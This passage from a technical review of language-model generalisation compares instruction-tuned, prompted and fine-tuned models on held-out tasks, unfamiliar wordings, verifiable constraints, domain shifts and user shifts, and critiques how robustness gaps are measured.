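The loss on the correct answer to a question is a closer measure of task performance, but it ignores the probabilities the model gives to the wrong answers. Suppose a model raises the probability of the correct answer from 1% to 5% while a wrong answer stays at 10%. The loss falls from 4.6 to 3.0, but the model still picks the wrong answer. Brandfonbrener's team found that on harder tests, accuracy stayed near chance until the loss fell below a certain level. In experiments by Mayilvahanan's team, a Mamba model's loss on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, followed a smooth curve although its accuracy never rose above chance.

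Accuracy is also harder to forecast. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed published results and found that task performance closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases. Small changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

Two models with the same loss may have the same accuracy, even if nobody can predict that accuracy. Several studies from 2026 support this for models with the same pretraining data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared two transformer designs that differ in where they rescale the values passing through each layer. On several tasks, including ARC-Easy, both designs followed the same trend of accuracy against pretraining loss. The models had at most 134 million parameters, and the team warns that the match breaks down when the data changes.

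*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that models with 14 million to 600 million parameters follow a single curve for each task, whether they trained on the same text several times or on paraphrases of it. Paraphrasing changes the training data, so perhaps the data has to differ in more than wording to shift the curve.

Even with the same data, a model with lower loss does not always do better on tasks. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) describes a model with 64 wide layers that had a clearly lower training loss than one with 256 narrow layers but did slightly worse on tasks. This seems to conflict with the finding by Kaplan's team that depth makes no difference, although their finding was about loss on other text and their models were less extreme. In *ArchSpace* (2026), the training recipe with the lowest loss did not have the best task score. However, all the recipes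 were within 1% of the lowest loss, and differences that small are of little use for predicting which model will do better on a task.

The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) reports a sharper reversal. Task scores rose as the loss fell in the first stage of pretraining, but in the second stage lower training losses were associated with worse task scores. The report attributes this to a mismatch between the second stage's data and the tasks. Only about 10% of that data was code, so a model could lower its average loss by getting better at everything else while its coding got worse.

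## Instruction-tuned models on tasks left out of their training

In the pretraining experiments, every model learned to predict the next token, and only the text changed. Instruction-tuning studies change the task as well. For example, a company with no labelled reviews or tweets might ask a model whether each tweet is positive, although nobody has tuned the model for sentiment analysis. Several teams have tested this by tuning a model on many kinds of task and scoring it on a kind they left out. Scores on the left-out tasks rise as the training covers more tasks and, usually, as the model grows. There is much less evidence on whether the gap between trained and untrained tasks shrinks.

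### The held-out-task design

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, sorted 62 public datasets into 12 task types, such as translation, sentiment analysis and natural language inference. To test a model on one type, they tuned it on the others, so each type they tested needed its own tuned model. Leaving out a single dataset would have been a weaker test, because a model tuned on MNLI, for example, has already been trained on inference, and only the sentences in ANLI are new to it. The researchers also left out task types closely related to the one being tested, such as paraphrase detection when they tested inference.

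Each dataset had ten templates, which turned a labelled example into an instruction and an answer. Up to three of the templates reversed the task, for instance by asking the model to write a movie review instead of judging one.

One example from the first round of ANLI is a short biography of Joey Heindle, a German singer who won a game show and whom a talent-show jury criticised every week. A template presents the biography, asks whether it supports the statement that people on television strongly disliked him, and lists three options: yes, no, and impossible to say. The correct answer is yes. The model's tuning included other tasks with lists of options, but no inference tasks. On 1,000 examples from this round, the tuned model's accuracy averaged 47.7% over eight templates, compared with 39.6% before tuning and 33.3% for guessing.

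The tuned model, called FLAN, was a decoder with 137 billion parameters. The next table gives some of FLAN's results. The last column shows the accuracy of a smaller model, BERT Large or an 11-billion-parameter T5, trained on the task itself.

| Test dataset | Guessing | Before tuning | FLAN | Smaller model trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, first round (inference) | 33.3 | 39.6 | 47.7 | 57.4 |
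| RTE (inference) | 50.0 | 73.3 | 78.3 | 92.5 |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 25.0 | 41.8 | 77.4 | 85.4 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 25.0 | 57.0 | 56.4 | 47.3 |
| Yelp reviews (sentiment) | 50.0 | 84.7 | 97.8 | 98.1 |
| Sentiment140 tweets (sentiment) | 50.0 | 41.4 | 69.9 | 87.0 |

Without tuning on sentiment analysis, FLAN nearly matched a BERT Large trained on Yelp reviews, but on tweets it scored 17 points below a BERT Large trained on tweets. Five solved examples in the prompt raised the untuned model's score from 41.4% to 63.3% on the tweets, so much of FLAN's advantage over that model may have come from making clear what kind of answer the task required.

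Instruction tuning did not improve FLAN's performance on HellaSwag, where the model only has to continue a passage. FLAN beat the untuned model on only three of seven datasets covering commonsense reasoning and coreference (working out what a pronoun refers to). Wei and colleagues suggest that instructions add little when the task already resembles pretraining.

FLAN's best-known result is that it outscored GPT-3, an OpenAI decoder with 175 billion parameters, on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had examples in its prompt. That count uses whichever template scored best on a separate set of labelled examples. A company without labels could not choose its wording that way, so the averages in the table are the fairer guide.

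The design also depends on how researchers divide the tasks. When Wei and colleagues left out sentiment analysis, their training data still included a summarisation dataset of Rotten Tomatoes film reviews. A task left out of the instruction data may also appear in the pretraining data.

### More tasks and larger models

Wei and colleagues tested how much the variety of tasks mattered by tuning models on between one and seven types of task and scoring them on three others (inference, commonsense reasoning, and questions answered from memory). The average score on those three rose with each added type except sentiment analysis, and it had not levelled off at seven. Using up to four datasets of each type instead of one also raised the score by almost 10%, but writing more templates for each dataset made hardly any difference.

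FLAN's gain came partly from the instructions themselves, not only from practice on many tasks. It averaged 55.2 on four task types left out of its training, while a model trained on the same examples without instructions averaged 37.3.

In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) built T0 from an 11-billion-parameter T5. They trained a single model with four task types left out: inference, coreference, sentence completion, and deciding which sense of a word a sentence uses. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets, although GPT-3 is about 16 times larger.

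They then increased the number of training datasets from 39 to 49 and finally 55, which raised the median score at each step on all five datasets that remained unseen throughout. Unlike Wei and colleagues, they also found that extra prompt wordings helped. Using an average of 5.7 prompts per dataset instead of one raised the median score on 8 of the 11 test datasets.

Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) used many more tasks in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, a collection of 1,616 tasks of 76 types. Each task has solved examples and a written definition, which averages 57 words. They set aside 12 types for testing and removed from the training data any task built from the same dataset as a test task, which left 757 English training tasks and 119 English test tasks. They used T5 models and put two solved examples in each prompt, so the results are few-shot. They scored the models with ROUGE-L,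 which measures the overlap between a model's answer and the reference answer.

Scores on the tasks left out of training rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training tasks, so each doubling of that number added about the same number of points, up to all 757 tasks. Doubling model size had a similarly regular effect, up to 11 billion parameters. A T5 Large tuned on all 757 tasks scored 48.0, nearly matching the 48.4 scored by a T5 about four times its size tuned on 128 tasks.

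Adding more examples of the same tasks helped much less than adding new tasks, and scores levelled off at 64 examples per task. A developer with a fixed labelling budget would therefore do better to spread it over many tasks than to label thousands of examples for a few.

### Why small models gained in one study and lost in another

Wei and colleagues also tuned smaller versions of their decoder. Tuning raised scores on the tasks left out of training at 68 billion and 137 billion parameters, but lowered them at 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning the roughly 40 training tasks may use up a small model's capacity and leave none for new tasks. But Sanh and colleagues found gains at both 11 billion and 3 billion parameters.

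Sanh and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that T5 was pretrained to fill in missing words, which often works better for fine-tuning than predicting the next word. The second is that their prompts were more varied. In one, a website administrator asks the model whether two questions are the same and can be merged.

Wang and colleagues' later results fit the explanation about T5 better than the other two. After tuning on 757 tasks, a T5 Large with less than a billion parameters scored 48.0, while an untuned T5 with 11 billion parameters scored 30.2. If 40 tasks could use up the capacity of an 8-billion-parameter decoder, 757 should have exceeded the capacity of a model a tenth of its size. Each task also had only one definition, so varied wordings of a task cannot explain the gain.

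The comparisons with untuned models also differed. Wei and colleagues gave their untuned decoder prompts written for GPT-3, which look like ordinary text to continue, because it could not use FLAN's instructions. When asked to translate "The dog runs" into French, it wrote more English about the dog. Sanh and colleagues gave the untuned T5 the same prompts as T0, and many of them may have been as unsuitable for it as FLAN's instructions were for the untuned decoder. Wang and colleagues' untuned T5 scored barely higher than copying the answer from a random example in the prompt, which scores 28.5. It is easier for a tuned model to beat a baseline that cannot use the prompt, so the T5 studies may overstate what small models learn about new tasks.

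No experiment changed these factors one at a time. The losses below 8 billion parameters occurred with that decoder and training mixture, but they do not establish a minimum model size for instruction tuning.

### Higher scores and smaller gaps

Instruction tuning can improve a model's scores on held-out tasks without narrowing the gap between those tasks and the ones it trained on, because scores on the trained tasks may rise as much or more. The gap may also exist because the held-out tasks are harder, so the target drop is a better measure. Here, it is the difference between the model's score on a held-out task and the score of a similar model trained on that task.

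Wang and colleagues come closest to measuring this. They trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 directly on 1,000 examples of each English test task, and it scored 74.3. The untuned T5 scored 30.2, and a T5 of the same size that was instruction-tuned on other tasks scored 62.0. Instruction tuning therefore reduced the gap with the directly trained model from 44.1 points to 12.3, or by nearly three-quarters.

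They give this upper estimate for only one size of English model, so the result shows that tuning narrowed the gap but not whether larger models have smaller gaps. Sanh and colleagues report higher scores on tasks left out of training but give no comparable estimate for T0. Wei and colleagues list scores for models trained on the tasks, but those models differ from FLAN in size and design, so the last column of the table above is only a rough benchmark.

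The gain also depends on the style of the instructions. On Wang and colleagues' test tasks, T0 scored 32.3, only 2.1 points above the untuned T5. Wang and colleagues suspect their long definitions differed too much from the short prompts used to train T0. In their experiments, a model trained on prompts with two solved examples scored 49.3 on prompts of that kind but 22.4 on prompts with only a definition. A model trained on definitions and examples together scored 42.1 on definitions alone, close to the 45.0 scored by a model trained only on definitions.

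*Evaluating the Robustness to Instructions of Large Language Models* (2023) proposes isolating the effect of the instruction by pairing trained and untrained tasks on the same input examples. This would prevent harder inputs from being mistaken for a harder task.

### Unfamiliar wordings

In *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) kept the test questions fixed and varied the instructions. They recruited 36 graduate students in NLP and, for each task, had 12 of them write an instruction in their own words, which produced 319 new wordings. They compared these with general instructions for the same kind of task from the models' tuning data.

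The test questions came from MMLU and from selected tasks in BIG-bench, a large collection with many contributors. The models were Flan-T5, which is T5 tuned on a larger collection of FLAN-style tasks; Alpaca, an instruction-tuned LLaMA model; and T0++, a version of T0 trained on more datasets. The table shows accuracy averaged over MMLU and three types of BIG-bench task.

| Model | Wordings from training | New wordings | Drop in points | Error ratio |
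|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3 billion | 57.3 | 54.2 | 3.1 | 1.07 |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | 61.4 | 59.2 | 2.2 | 1.06 |
| Alpaca, 7 billion | 44.1 | 38.5 | 5.6 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 13 billion | 49.1 | 43.9 | 5.2 | 1.10 |
| T0++, 11 billion | 52.6 | 49.8 | 2.8 | 1.06 |

The five drops average 3.8 points. Sun and colleagues report an average of more than five points, and elsewhere give 6.9 for the larger Flan-T5, but neither figure matches their detailed results. Some individual losses are much larger than the averages. On BIG-bench tasks with several categories to choose from, the smaller Alpaca's score fell from 32.1% to 16.4%.

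The larger model in each family lost slightly less performance on new wordings, but the differences were small compared with the variation between wordings. For the larger Flan-T5, the standard deviation across new wordings was 5.2 points. The team tested Flan-T5 at sizes from 80 million to 11 billion parameters and found no sign that the gap between familiar and new wordings shrank with size. They say models above 175 billion parameters may be more robust.

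Accuracy dropped least on MMLU, by at most 0.9 points for every model except the smaller Alpaca. The students' instructions for MMLU were general requests to answer a multiple-choice question, and the model's internal representations of them were close to those of the training instructions. The more a new wording differed from anything in training, the more accuracy tended to fall.

On seven BIG-bench datasets, the larger Flan-T5 did better on average with a familiar instruction for a different task than with a correct but unfamiliar one. For example, when the question was which language a sentence is in, the familiar instruction might ask the model to name the category that four words belong to. The wrong instruction asked for the same form of answer, such as a choice from a list, and the model could perhaps work out the rest from the question. Even so, a correct description of the task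 should have helped more than an irrelevant one.

A later version of *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* adds two comparisons. Including solved examples in the prompt reduced the loss slightly on average, but the effect depended heavily on the choice of examples. LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, had better pretraining but was not markedly more robust after the same instruction tuning.

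Models without instruction tuning are also sensitive to prompt wording, so such sensitivity in tuned models doesn't show that tuning makes wording matter more. Sanh and colleagues tried ten wordings of an inference test on GPT-3, which had no instruction tuning. It scored 58.8% with the wording from GPT-3's developers and around 53%, hardly better than guessing, with most of the other nine. In their T0 experiments, training on more wordings per dataset usually narrowed the spread in scores between prompts. Adding datasets raised the median score but did not reliably narrow the spread.

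### Constraints absent from training

IFEval, a benchmark from 2023, is a more exact test of whether a model follows new instructions. It adds constraints to ordinary requests, such as a limit on the number of sentences, and a short program checks whether the answer obeys them. It has only 25 kinds of constraint. Some developers built training data around them, and models with as few as two billion parameters came to score above 80%.

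*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, which attaches 58 other constraints to 300 requests from real users. One constraint requires the answer to contain two statements for every question. Leading models in mid-2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, scored below 50%, though newer models have since replaced them.

The team also wrote 29 constraints for training and combined them with the 25 from IFEval. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for each constraint it satisfies. The next table follows Tülu 3, an openly documented model with eight billion parameters, through successive kinds of training.

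| Tülu 3 after | IFEval | IFBench | Absolute gap | Relative drop | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.8 | 20.7 | 52.1 | 72% | 2.9 |
| Training on preferences | 81.1 | 25.5 | 55.6 | 69% | 3.9 |
| Training on constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 47.6 | 52% | 7.1 |

Pyatkin and colleagues trained a model on constraints, which raised its score on the new constraints in IFBench by 19 points and narrowed the absolute gap between its IFEval and IFBench scores by eight. But the training removed more than half of the model's failures on IFEval and only about a quarter of those on IFBench, so the ratio of IFBench to IFEval errors nearly doubled. The model therefore became more robust as measured by the absolute gap, but less robust as measured by the error ratio.

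The gap also reflects difficulty as well as novelty, because the team deliberately chose challenging constraints for IFBench. Keeping a ratio of two statements to every question is probably harder than staying under a sentence limit, even for a model trained on both. To measure the drop due to novelty alone, researchers would have to train a comparable model on the IFBench constraints.

Two of the team's smaller experiments avoid this problem by keeping the IFEval test fixed. In one, the team left a whole category of constraints out of training. Leaving out length limits or keyword rules lowered the IFEval score most, while leaving out capitalization or formatting rules barely affected it. Training on the remaining constraints evidently teaches some of the missing skills better than others.

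In the other experiment, the model was trained on the same types of constraint it was tested on, but with different numbers. For example, it might be trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits below 20. It consistently scored lower than a model trained on the tested range. Training on a wider range that included the tested one worked as well as training on the tested range alone, and often better.

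Variety in training also helped on IFBench. Training on prompts with five or six constraints produced better results than training on simpler prompts, even though IFBench never uses more than two. Adding more of IFEval's constraints to the 29 new ones affected IFBench scores less than IFEval scores.

Despite these gains, constraint training lowered Tülu's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, from 33.5 to 21.3. The trained models tended to prioritize the constraint over the request, which is a problem when the two conflict, as in a request for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice. Pyatkin and colleagues suggest adding a reward for overall quality.

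*Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) still uses IFBench as a harder test alongside IFEval. Other researchers have moved to requirements that a short program cannot check. *LIFT* (2026) describes two new benchmarks, AdvancedIF and ComplexConstraints, in which experts write a list of up to 40 criteria for each request. *LIFT* reports that rewarding a model for meeting such criteria also improved its results on instruction-following tests outside its training. This improvement does not establish the size of the gap between the model's performance on trained and held-out tasks.

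## Prompted and instruction-tuned models on shifted domains and users

The company's task stays the same when its text changes from Amazon reviews to tweets. It could fine-tune a small model on the reviews and run it on the tweets, or ignore the reviews and describe the task to a large instruction-tuned model. Prompted models often lose fewer points than fine-tuned ones when the text changes. In the BOSS experiments, though, most of that difference came from prompted models scoring lower on the familiar text rather than higher on the unfamiliar text.

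### Fine-tuned and prompted models on BOSS

Yuan and colleagues compared five models with a smaller model fully fine-tuned on each ID dataset, which was DeBERTa for named entity recognition and T5 for the other four tasks. Of the five, T5-3B and LLaMA-7B were not instruction-tuned, while T0-3B, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo were. OpenAI has long since replaced the last two with newer models. In the table below, every row except the first gives zero-shot results. The SQuAD and NewsQA scores are F1 and the rest are accuracy.

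| Model | Amazon (ID) | Tweets | DynaSent | MNLI (ID) | WANLI | SQuAD (ID) | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned T5 | 90.9 | 49.9 | 47.4 | 89.4 | 63.3 | 93.1 | 63.8 |
| T5-3B | 84.6 | 34.3 | 33.6 | 35.4 | 37.2 | 46.6 | 21.4 |
| T0-3B | 88.3 | 41.1 | 43.8 | 44.5 | 39.8 | 80.8 | 54.2 |
| LLaMA-7B | 75.7 | 37.6 | 54.1 | 32.8 | 44.4 | 59.0 | 40.8 |
| text-davinci-003 | 82.9 | 66.9 | 70.1 | 69.7 | 52.2 | 83.7 | 54.8 |
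| gpt-3.5-turbo | 85.6 | 68.3 | 74.5 | 68.8 | 49.0 | 81.2 | 47.7 |

On the tweets, gpt-3.5-turbo was right 68.3% of the time and the T5 fine-tuned on Amazon reviews 49.9%, so the company should use the prompted model. Across the benchmark, though, the fine-tuned reference beat zero-shot gpt-3.5-turbo on all five ID datasets, by margins from 5 points in sentiment analysis to 43 in named entity recognition. Zero-shot gpt-3.5-turbo was ahead on eight of the 15 OOD datasets. With a few ID examples in the prompt, gpt-3.5-turbo was ahead on seven and text-davinci-003 on nine. Yuan and colleagues advise prioritizing prompted models with in-context examples on OOD text, but these counts support that advice only weakly.

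Much of the prompted model's lead came from constructed tests. On the six OOD datasets that people or programs wrote to be difficult, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 9.9 points higher than the reference on average. On the nine from ordinary sources, such as tweets, contracts and news, it scored 1.4 points lower. It did badly on named entity recognition everywhere, which accounts for that deficit. Without that task, it led by 5.9 points on the datasets from ordinary sources. Even this lead may be overstated, because the team chose its OOD datasets partly for how badly a T5 did on them.

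### Where the smaller gap comes from

Two shifts from the table show that a small gap can arise in very different ways. The measures are those defined earlier, applied to the fine-tuned T5 and zero-shot gpt-3.5-turbo.

| Measure | Amazon to DynaSent: fine-tuned | Amazon to DynaSent: prompted | MNLI to WANLI: fine-tuned | MNLI to WANLI: prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute gap | 43.6 | 11.2 | 26.1 | 19.8 |
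| Relative drop | 47.9% | 13.0% | 29.2% | 28.8% |
| Error ratio | 5.8 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| Logit difference | 2.41 | 0.71 | 1.59 | 0.83 |

On DynaSent, the prompted model has the smaller gap on every measure and scores 27 points higher. Its effective robustness is probably high too. Among the fine-tuned models, DynaSent scores rose with Amazon scores, so a fine-tuned model that scored 85.6 on Amazon would probably score below 47 on DynaSent, where gpt-3.5-turbo scored 74.5.

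On WANLI, the prompted model, gpt-3.5-turbo, again has the smaller absolute gap, and its error ratio is less than half the fine-tuned model's. But it scores 21 points lower on MNLI and 14 points lower on WANLI, so the fine-tuned model is the better choice for WANLI despite its larger gap. Both models lose almost the same share of their MNLI score on WANLI. If random guessing among the three labels would score 33%, the fine-tuned model loses 47% of its score above that level and the prompted model loses 56%.

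A little algebra separates the two cases. Write F for the fine-tuned model and P for the prompted one. The difference between their gaps is then

gap(F) − gap(P) = [ID(F) − ID(P)] + [OOD(P) − OOD(F)]

The first bracket is the fine-tuned model's lead on the dataset it trained on, and the second is the prompted model's lead on the new text. From Amazon to DynaSent, the fine-tuned model's gap is 32.4 points larger than the prompted model's, which is the sum of its 5.3-point lead on Amazon and the prompted model's 27.1-point lead on DynaSent. From MNLI to WANLI, the fine-tuned model's gap is 6.3 points larger, which is its 20.6-point lead on MNLI minus its 14.4-point lead on WANLI.

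Over all 15 shifts, the fine-tuned reference had an average gap about 22 points larger than zero-shot gpt-3.5-turbo's. About 19 of those points were home advantage, and only about 3 came from higher OOD scores. (Yuan and colleagues print two slightly different sets of toxicity scores for the reference model, but the other set barely changes these averages.)

Some of a fine-tuned model's in-domain advantage reflects the dataset's labeling conventions more than skill at the task. In the Amazon data, "neutral" means a three-star review, and a model fine-tuned on thousands of these reviews learns what people write when they give three stars. A prompted model has only the word "neutral" to interpret. Knowing the convention helps on Amazon reviews but may be useless or harmful on tweets, whose labels don't come from stars.

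### What "in-distribution" means without a training set

Amazon reviews are the ID dataset in these comparisons because the reference model was trained on them. gpt-3.5-turbo did not go through that training, so for it the Amazon test is just another sentiment test. It is unknown whether reviews or tweets were more common in its pretraining data. Its 17-point loss from reviews to tweets is called a robustness gap only because of how the reference model was trained. If that model had been trained on labelled tweets and then tested on reviews, the same two gpt-3.5-turbo scores would appear as a 17-point gain.

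The zero target drop for zero-shot prompting implies that such a difference mostly reflects how hard the two tests are. LLaMA-7B, for example, scored 32.8% on MNLI and 44.4% on WANLI. The model was at or near guessing on MNLI, so the higher WANLI score is only an apparent improvement under shift.

Examples in the prompt give a model a small source domain. For ten of the OOD datasets, Yuan and colleagues report scores with ID examples and with matched OOD examples. The target drop, which is the second score minus the first, averaged 1.1 points for gpt-3.5-turbo, 0.0 for LLaMA-7B and −1.0 for text-davinci-003, so matching the examples to the test text made no consistent difference. On tweets, replacing example reviews with example tweets raised gpt-3.5-turbo's score by 1.5 points and lowered text-davinci-003's by 3.7. The clearest exception was NewsQA, where matched examples raised all three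 models' scores by between 1.4 and 6.3 points. Yuan and colleagues suggest that question-answering datasets differ in length and question style, so the model can learn more from matched examples about what sort of answer to give.

A handful of examples apparently gives a model almost no advantage on the domain they came from, which fits the small few-shot drops that Calderon and colleagues found. Most prompted models in this literature therefore have no such advantage to lose when the domain shifts. Their small gaps are evidence that they avoid one drawback of fine-tuning, a close fit to a single source, but not that they extend what they learned from one kind of text to another.

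The mix of labels can distort a gap further. T5-3B, prompted without examples, scored between 33.6% and 37.7% on the three OOD sentiment datasets, which is about chance, but 84.6% on Amazon. Most likely, it answered "positive" almost every time and most of the Amazon test reviews are positive. Yuan and colleagues describe balancing the labels in the Amazon training data but not in the test data. If so, gpt-3.5-turbo's 85.6% on Amazon is hardly better than always answering "positive", and neither model's drop from Amazon to DynaSent measures lost skill. The comparison on DynaSent itself, 74.5 against 47.4, does not have this problem.

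In an extreme case from toxicity detection, T0-3B correctly classified 10.6% of ordinary online comments and 80.9% of comments altered to evade a classifier. Its absolute gap was −70 points, which by that measure would make it the most robust model in the benchmark. A model that labeled nearly everything toxic would get such scores if few of the ordinary comments were toxic and most of the altered ones were. LLaMA-7B with examples in its prompt had the reverse pattern, with 89.7% on ordinary comments and 20.2% on altered ones, as would a model that labeled nearly everything harmless.

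### T0 and T5 as a test of instruction tuning

One pair of models in the BOSS results comes close to isolating the effect of instruction tuning. Yuan and colleagues gave the same zero-shot prompts to T0-3B and its untuned counterpart, T5-3B.

In question answering, T0 outscored T5-3B by 34 points on SQuAD, 33 on NewsQA, 26 on SearchQA and 23 on the adversarial questions. Because the gain was largest on SQuAD, the absolute gap between SQuAD and each of the three OOD datasets grew, for example from 27.8 to 39.0 points on the adversarial questions. The relative drop shrank on all three, for example from 54% to 33% on NewsQA. In sentiment analysis, T0 gained 4 points on Amazon and between 7 and 21 on the other datasets, so the absolute gap narrowed.

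However, T0 had already been tuned on sentiment analysis and question answering. According to Sanh and colleagues, its tuning data included Amazon reviews and adversarial questions like those in BOSS. Of the three tasks, its developers left out only natural language inference. On that task, T0 gained 9 points on MNLI, the in-distribution dataset, but only 3 on WANLI and 1.5 on ANLI. Both models scored exactly 46.29% on ContractNLI, which suggests that each gave the same answer every time.

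Comparing T0 with T5-3B is an imperfect test of instruction tuning for other reasons too. T0 started from a version of T5 with extra pretraining in next-word prediction, which makes prompts easier to use. T5-3B is a weak baseline, as in the earlier T5 studies, because it could do little with the prompts. Neither model found any correct names in named entity recognition, so that task can't be used to measure the effect of tuning.

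### Models tuned on other people's prompts

For an instruction-tuned model, the in-distribution data are the prompts it was tuned on. Seegmiller and Preum measured how models tuned on some people's prompts perform on other people's. They tuned three base models (Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B) on each of 27 slices of WildChat, using the first prompt of each English conversation and the OpenAI model's reply. They tested the resulting 81 models under 192 shifts in time, user group or place.

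For each shift, they also tuned a copy of the same base model, which they call the oracle, on data that included the target. If the test prompts came from California, for example, the oracle's training data included prompts from Californian users. Both models answered the same 100 test prompts, and OpenAI's GPT-4o picked the better reply or declared a tie. This comparison resembles a target drop but uses a judge's verdicts instead of scores.

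The next table gives the averages over the three base models. MAUVE compares the embeddings of two collections of text and is close to 1 when they are alike. Random pairs of WildChat samples scored 0.96.

| Shift | Losses to the oracle | Wins | Ties | Losses among decided comparisons | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 44.4% | 37.1% | 15.9% | 54% | 0.54 |
| User group | 87.2% | 1.8% | 9.3% | 98% | 0.61 |
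| Place | 88.2% | 1.0% | 8.8% | 99% | 0.05 |

The three loss rates average 73%, which Seegmiller and Preum describe in their summary as a large drop in performance. This figure is the share of head-to-head comparisons that the shifted model lost, not a 73% fall in accuracy or quality. A model would lose every comparison whether its replies were always slightly worse or always useless.

The loss rate also needs a different baseline, because two equally good models that tied 16% of the time would each lose about 42% of comparisons. The 44% loss rate for time is therefore close to no effect, and the shifted model's win rate of only 37% is better evidence that performance fell. Losses tended to increase with the delay between the tuning data and the test prompts. In one case, a Qwen2.5-7B tuned on the earliest data lost 53% of comparisons and won about 30% on prompts from several periods later.

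Doubling model size from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-14B did not help. The loss rate went from 44.1% to 45.1% for time, from 87.8% to 89.2% for user group, and from 88.5% to 88.3% for place. Each model was compared with an oracle of its own size, so these rates measure the relative disadvantage of having the wrong tuning data. The larger model may well have given unfamiliar users better replies than the smaller one. Differences between sizes also had little room to show, because 98% or 99% of decided comparisons were already lost.

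### Why the loss rate doubles

The measured shifts do not support reading the jump from 44% to 88% as a sign that changes of user or place do far more damage than changes of time. By MAUVE, user groups are slightly more alike than time periods, yet their loss rate is twice as high. Places are far less alike than user groups, but their loss rate is about the same. The closest pair of places, Tokyo and California, has a MAUVE score of 0.54, equal to the average for time periods, but the model tuned on Tokyo's prompts still lost 77% of its comparisons on California's.

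The way Seegmiller and Preum built the tuning sets accounts for at least part of the jump. Every model had 10,000 tuning prompts in the time and user-group tests and 5,000 in the place tests. In the time tests, the oracle's data came from every period up to and including the test period. For example, if the shifted model had periods 0 to 3 and the test came from period 7, the oracle had periods 0 to 7. Half of its data then came from periods the shifted model also used, and only about 1,250 of its 10,000 prompts came from the test period. In the other tests, all of the oracle's data came from the target group and none from the shifted model's group. An oracle tuned only on the test period might have won far more of the time tests.

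Templated prompts could also give the oracle an advantage. Seegmiller and Preum read 90 pairs of prompts and found that heavy users often reuse one template, such as a request for a very short reply to an inserted message. They removed exact duplicates, but prompts that put different messages into the same template remained. An oracle tuned on dozens of these prompts would have learned what kind of reply the template calls for.

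Templates alone cannot explain the user-group result, though. Only three of the eight groups consist of high-volume users. If the oracle's advantage came mainly from their templates, the loss rate should have been high when those groups were the target and much lower otherwise, but it barely varied, with a standard deviation of 4 points. A broader version of the same problem remains possible. The team did not separate training and test data by individual user, so the oracle may have trained on earlier prompts from the same people whose prompts it then answered. The published examples from Pennsylvania include two requests for scripts about college sports teams, which could easily have come from one person.

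Better tuning data in some groups is a less likely cause. WildChat contains replies from several OpenAI models, so a group that mostly used a stronger one would have better replies to learn from. But a model tuned on that group's data should also beat other groups' oracles on those groups' prompts. Shifted models won only 1.8% of comparisons between user groups, so the oracle had the advantage in nearly every pairing.

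Judge bias is harder to rule out. GPT-4o judged all three kinds of shift with the same instructions, so a general preference for, say, the second reply shown should have affected the time results as well. But a small, consistent difference in length or format can lead a judge to favor one side almost every time. Seegmiller and Preum acknowledge that such judges have limitations, but they do not report checking the verdicts by swapping the order of the replies.

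As a control, comparing models tuned on random pairs of WildChat samples would help settle the matter, because each model should win about as often as it loses. The paper uses such pairs to calibrate MAUVE but reports no loss rates for models tuned on them. If the supposed oracle still won nearly every time, the cause would be the test procedure rather than the users.

The measured difference between places also partly reflects language, since one of the examples from Paris is in French even though the team had selected English conversations. For a company, the time result is probably the most realistic of the three, since a developer who retunes a model usually keeps the old data and adds the new.

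### Medicine and law since 2025

Recent studies of specialised text mostly find the same pattern as BOSS. Fine-tuned models perform well in their training domain but much worse in others, while large prompted models have an advantage when no matching training data exists.

Fine-tuned models can degrade severely even when the shift is within medicine. *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language* (2026) fine-tunes GatorTron, an encoder pretrained on clinical text, to spot biased language in obstetric and gynaecological notes. The best configuration's F1 score dropped by 44% on MIMIC-IV, a public collection of hospital records. The study attributes the drop to the change of medical specialty, since the models coped well with a change of healthcare system. A hospital that tests a model only on another hospital's notes from the same specialty could therefore miss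 this kind of drop.

*A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026) reports the scores needed to calculate a target drop. ModernBERT, a recent encoder, was trained on data from one clinical cohort and reached an accuracy of only about 0.55 on another in a binary classification task. A few examples from the new cohort raised accuracy to about 0.62, and full fine-tuning on that cohort raised it to 0.84. The target drop was therefore about 29 points, and it came from training on a different cohort rather than from the new cohort being too hard for the model.

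Small models seldom perform well without fine-tuning. On three tasks with pathology reports, *Small or Large?* (2025) found that small encoders without task training scored at most 0.40, 0.01 and 0.13, while a large language model with only a prompt scored 0.76, 0.54 and 0.65. Fine-tuning greatly improved the small models but also tied them to the dataset they were trained on.

For new datasets, scale looks more useful than a modest amount of specialised training. *Small LLMs for Medical NLP* (2026) tuned small language models on Italian medical tasks and tested them on six datasets left out of the training. Tuning improved scores on these out-of-distribution datasets, though much less than on the training datasets, and the tuned models still scored below Qwen3-32B, which had no specialised training but was given four examples in its prompt.

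*Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for models that grade other models' answers. Prompting a large model was preferable to fine-tuning when the only available training data came from another domain, and zero-shot performance generally improved with model size.

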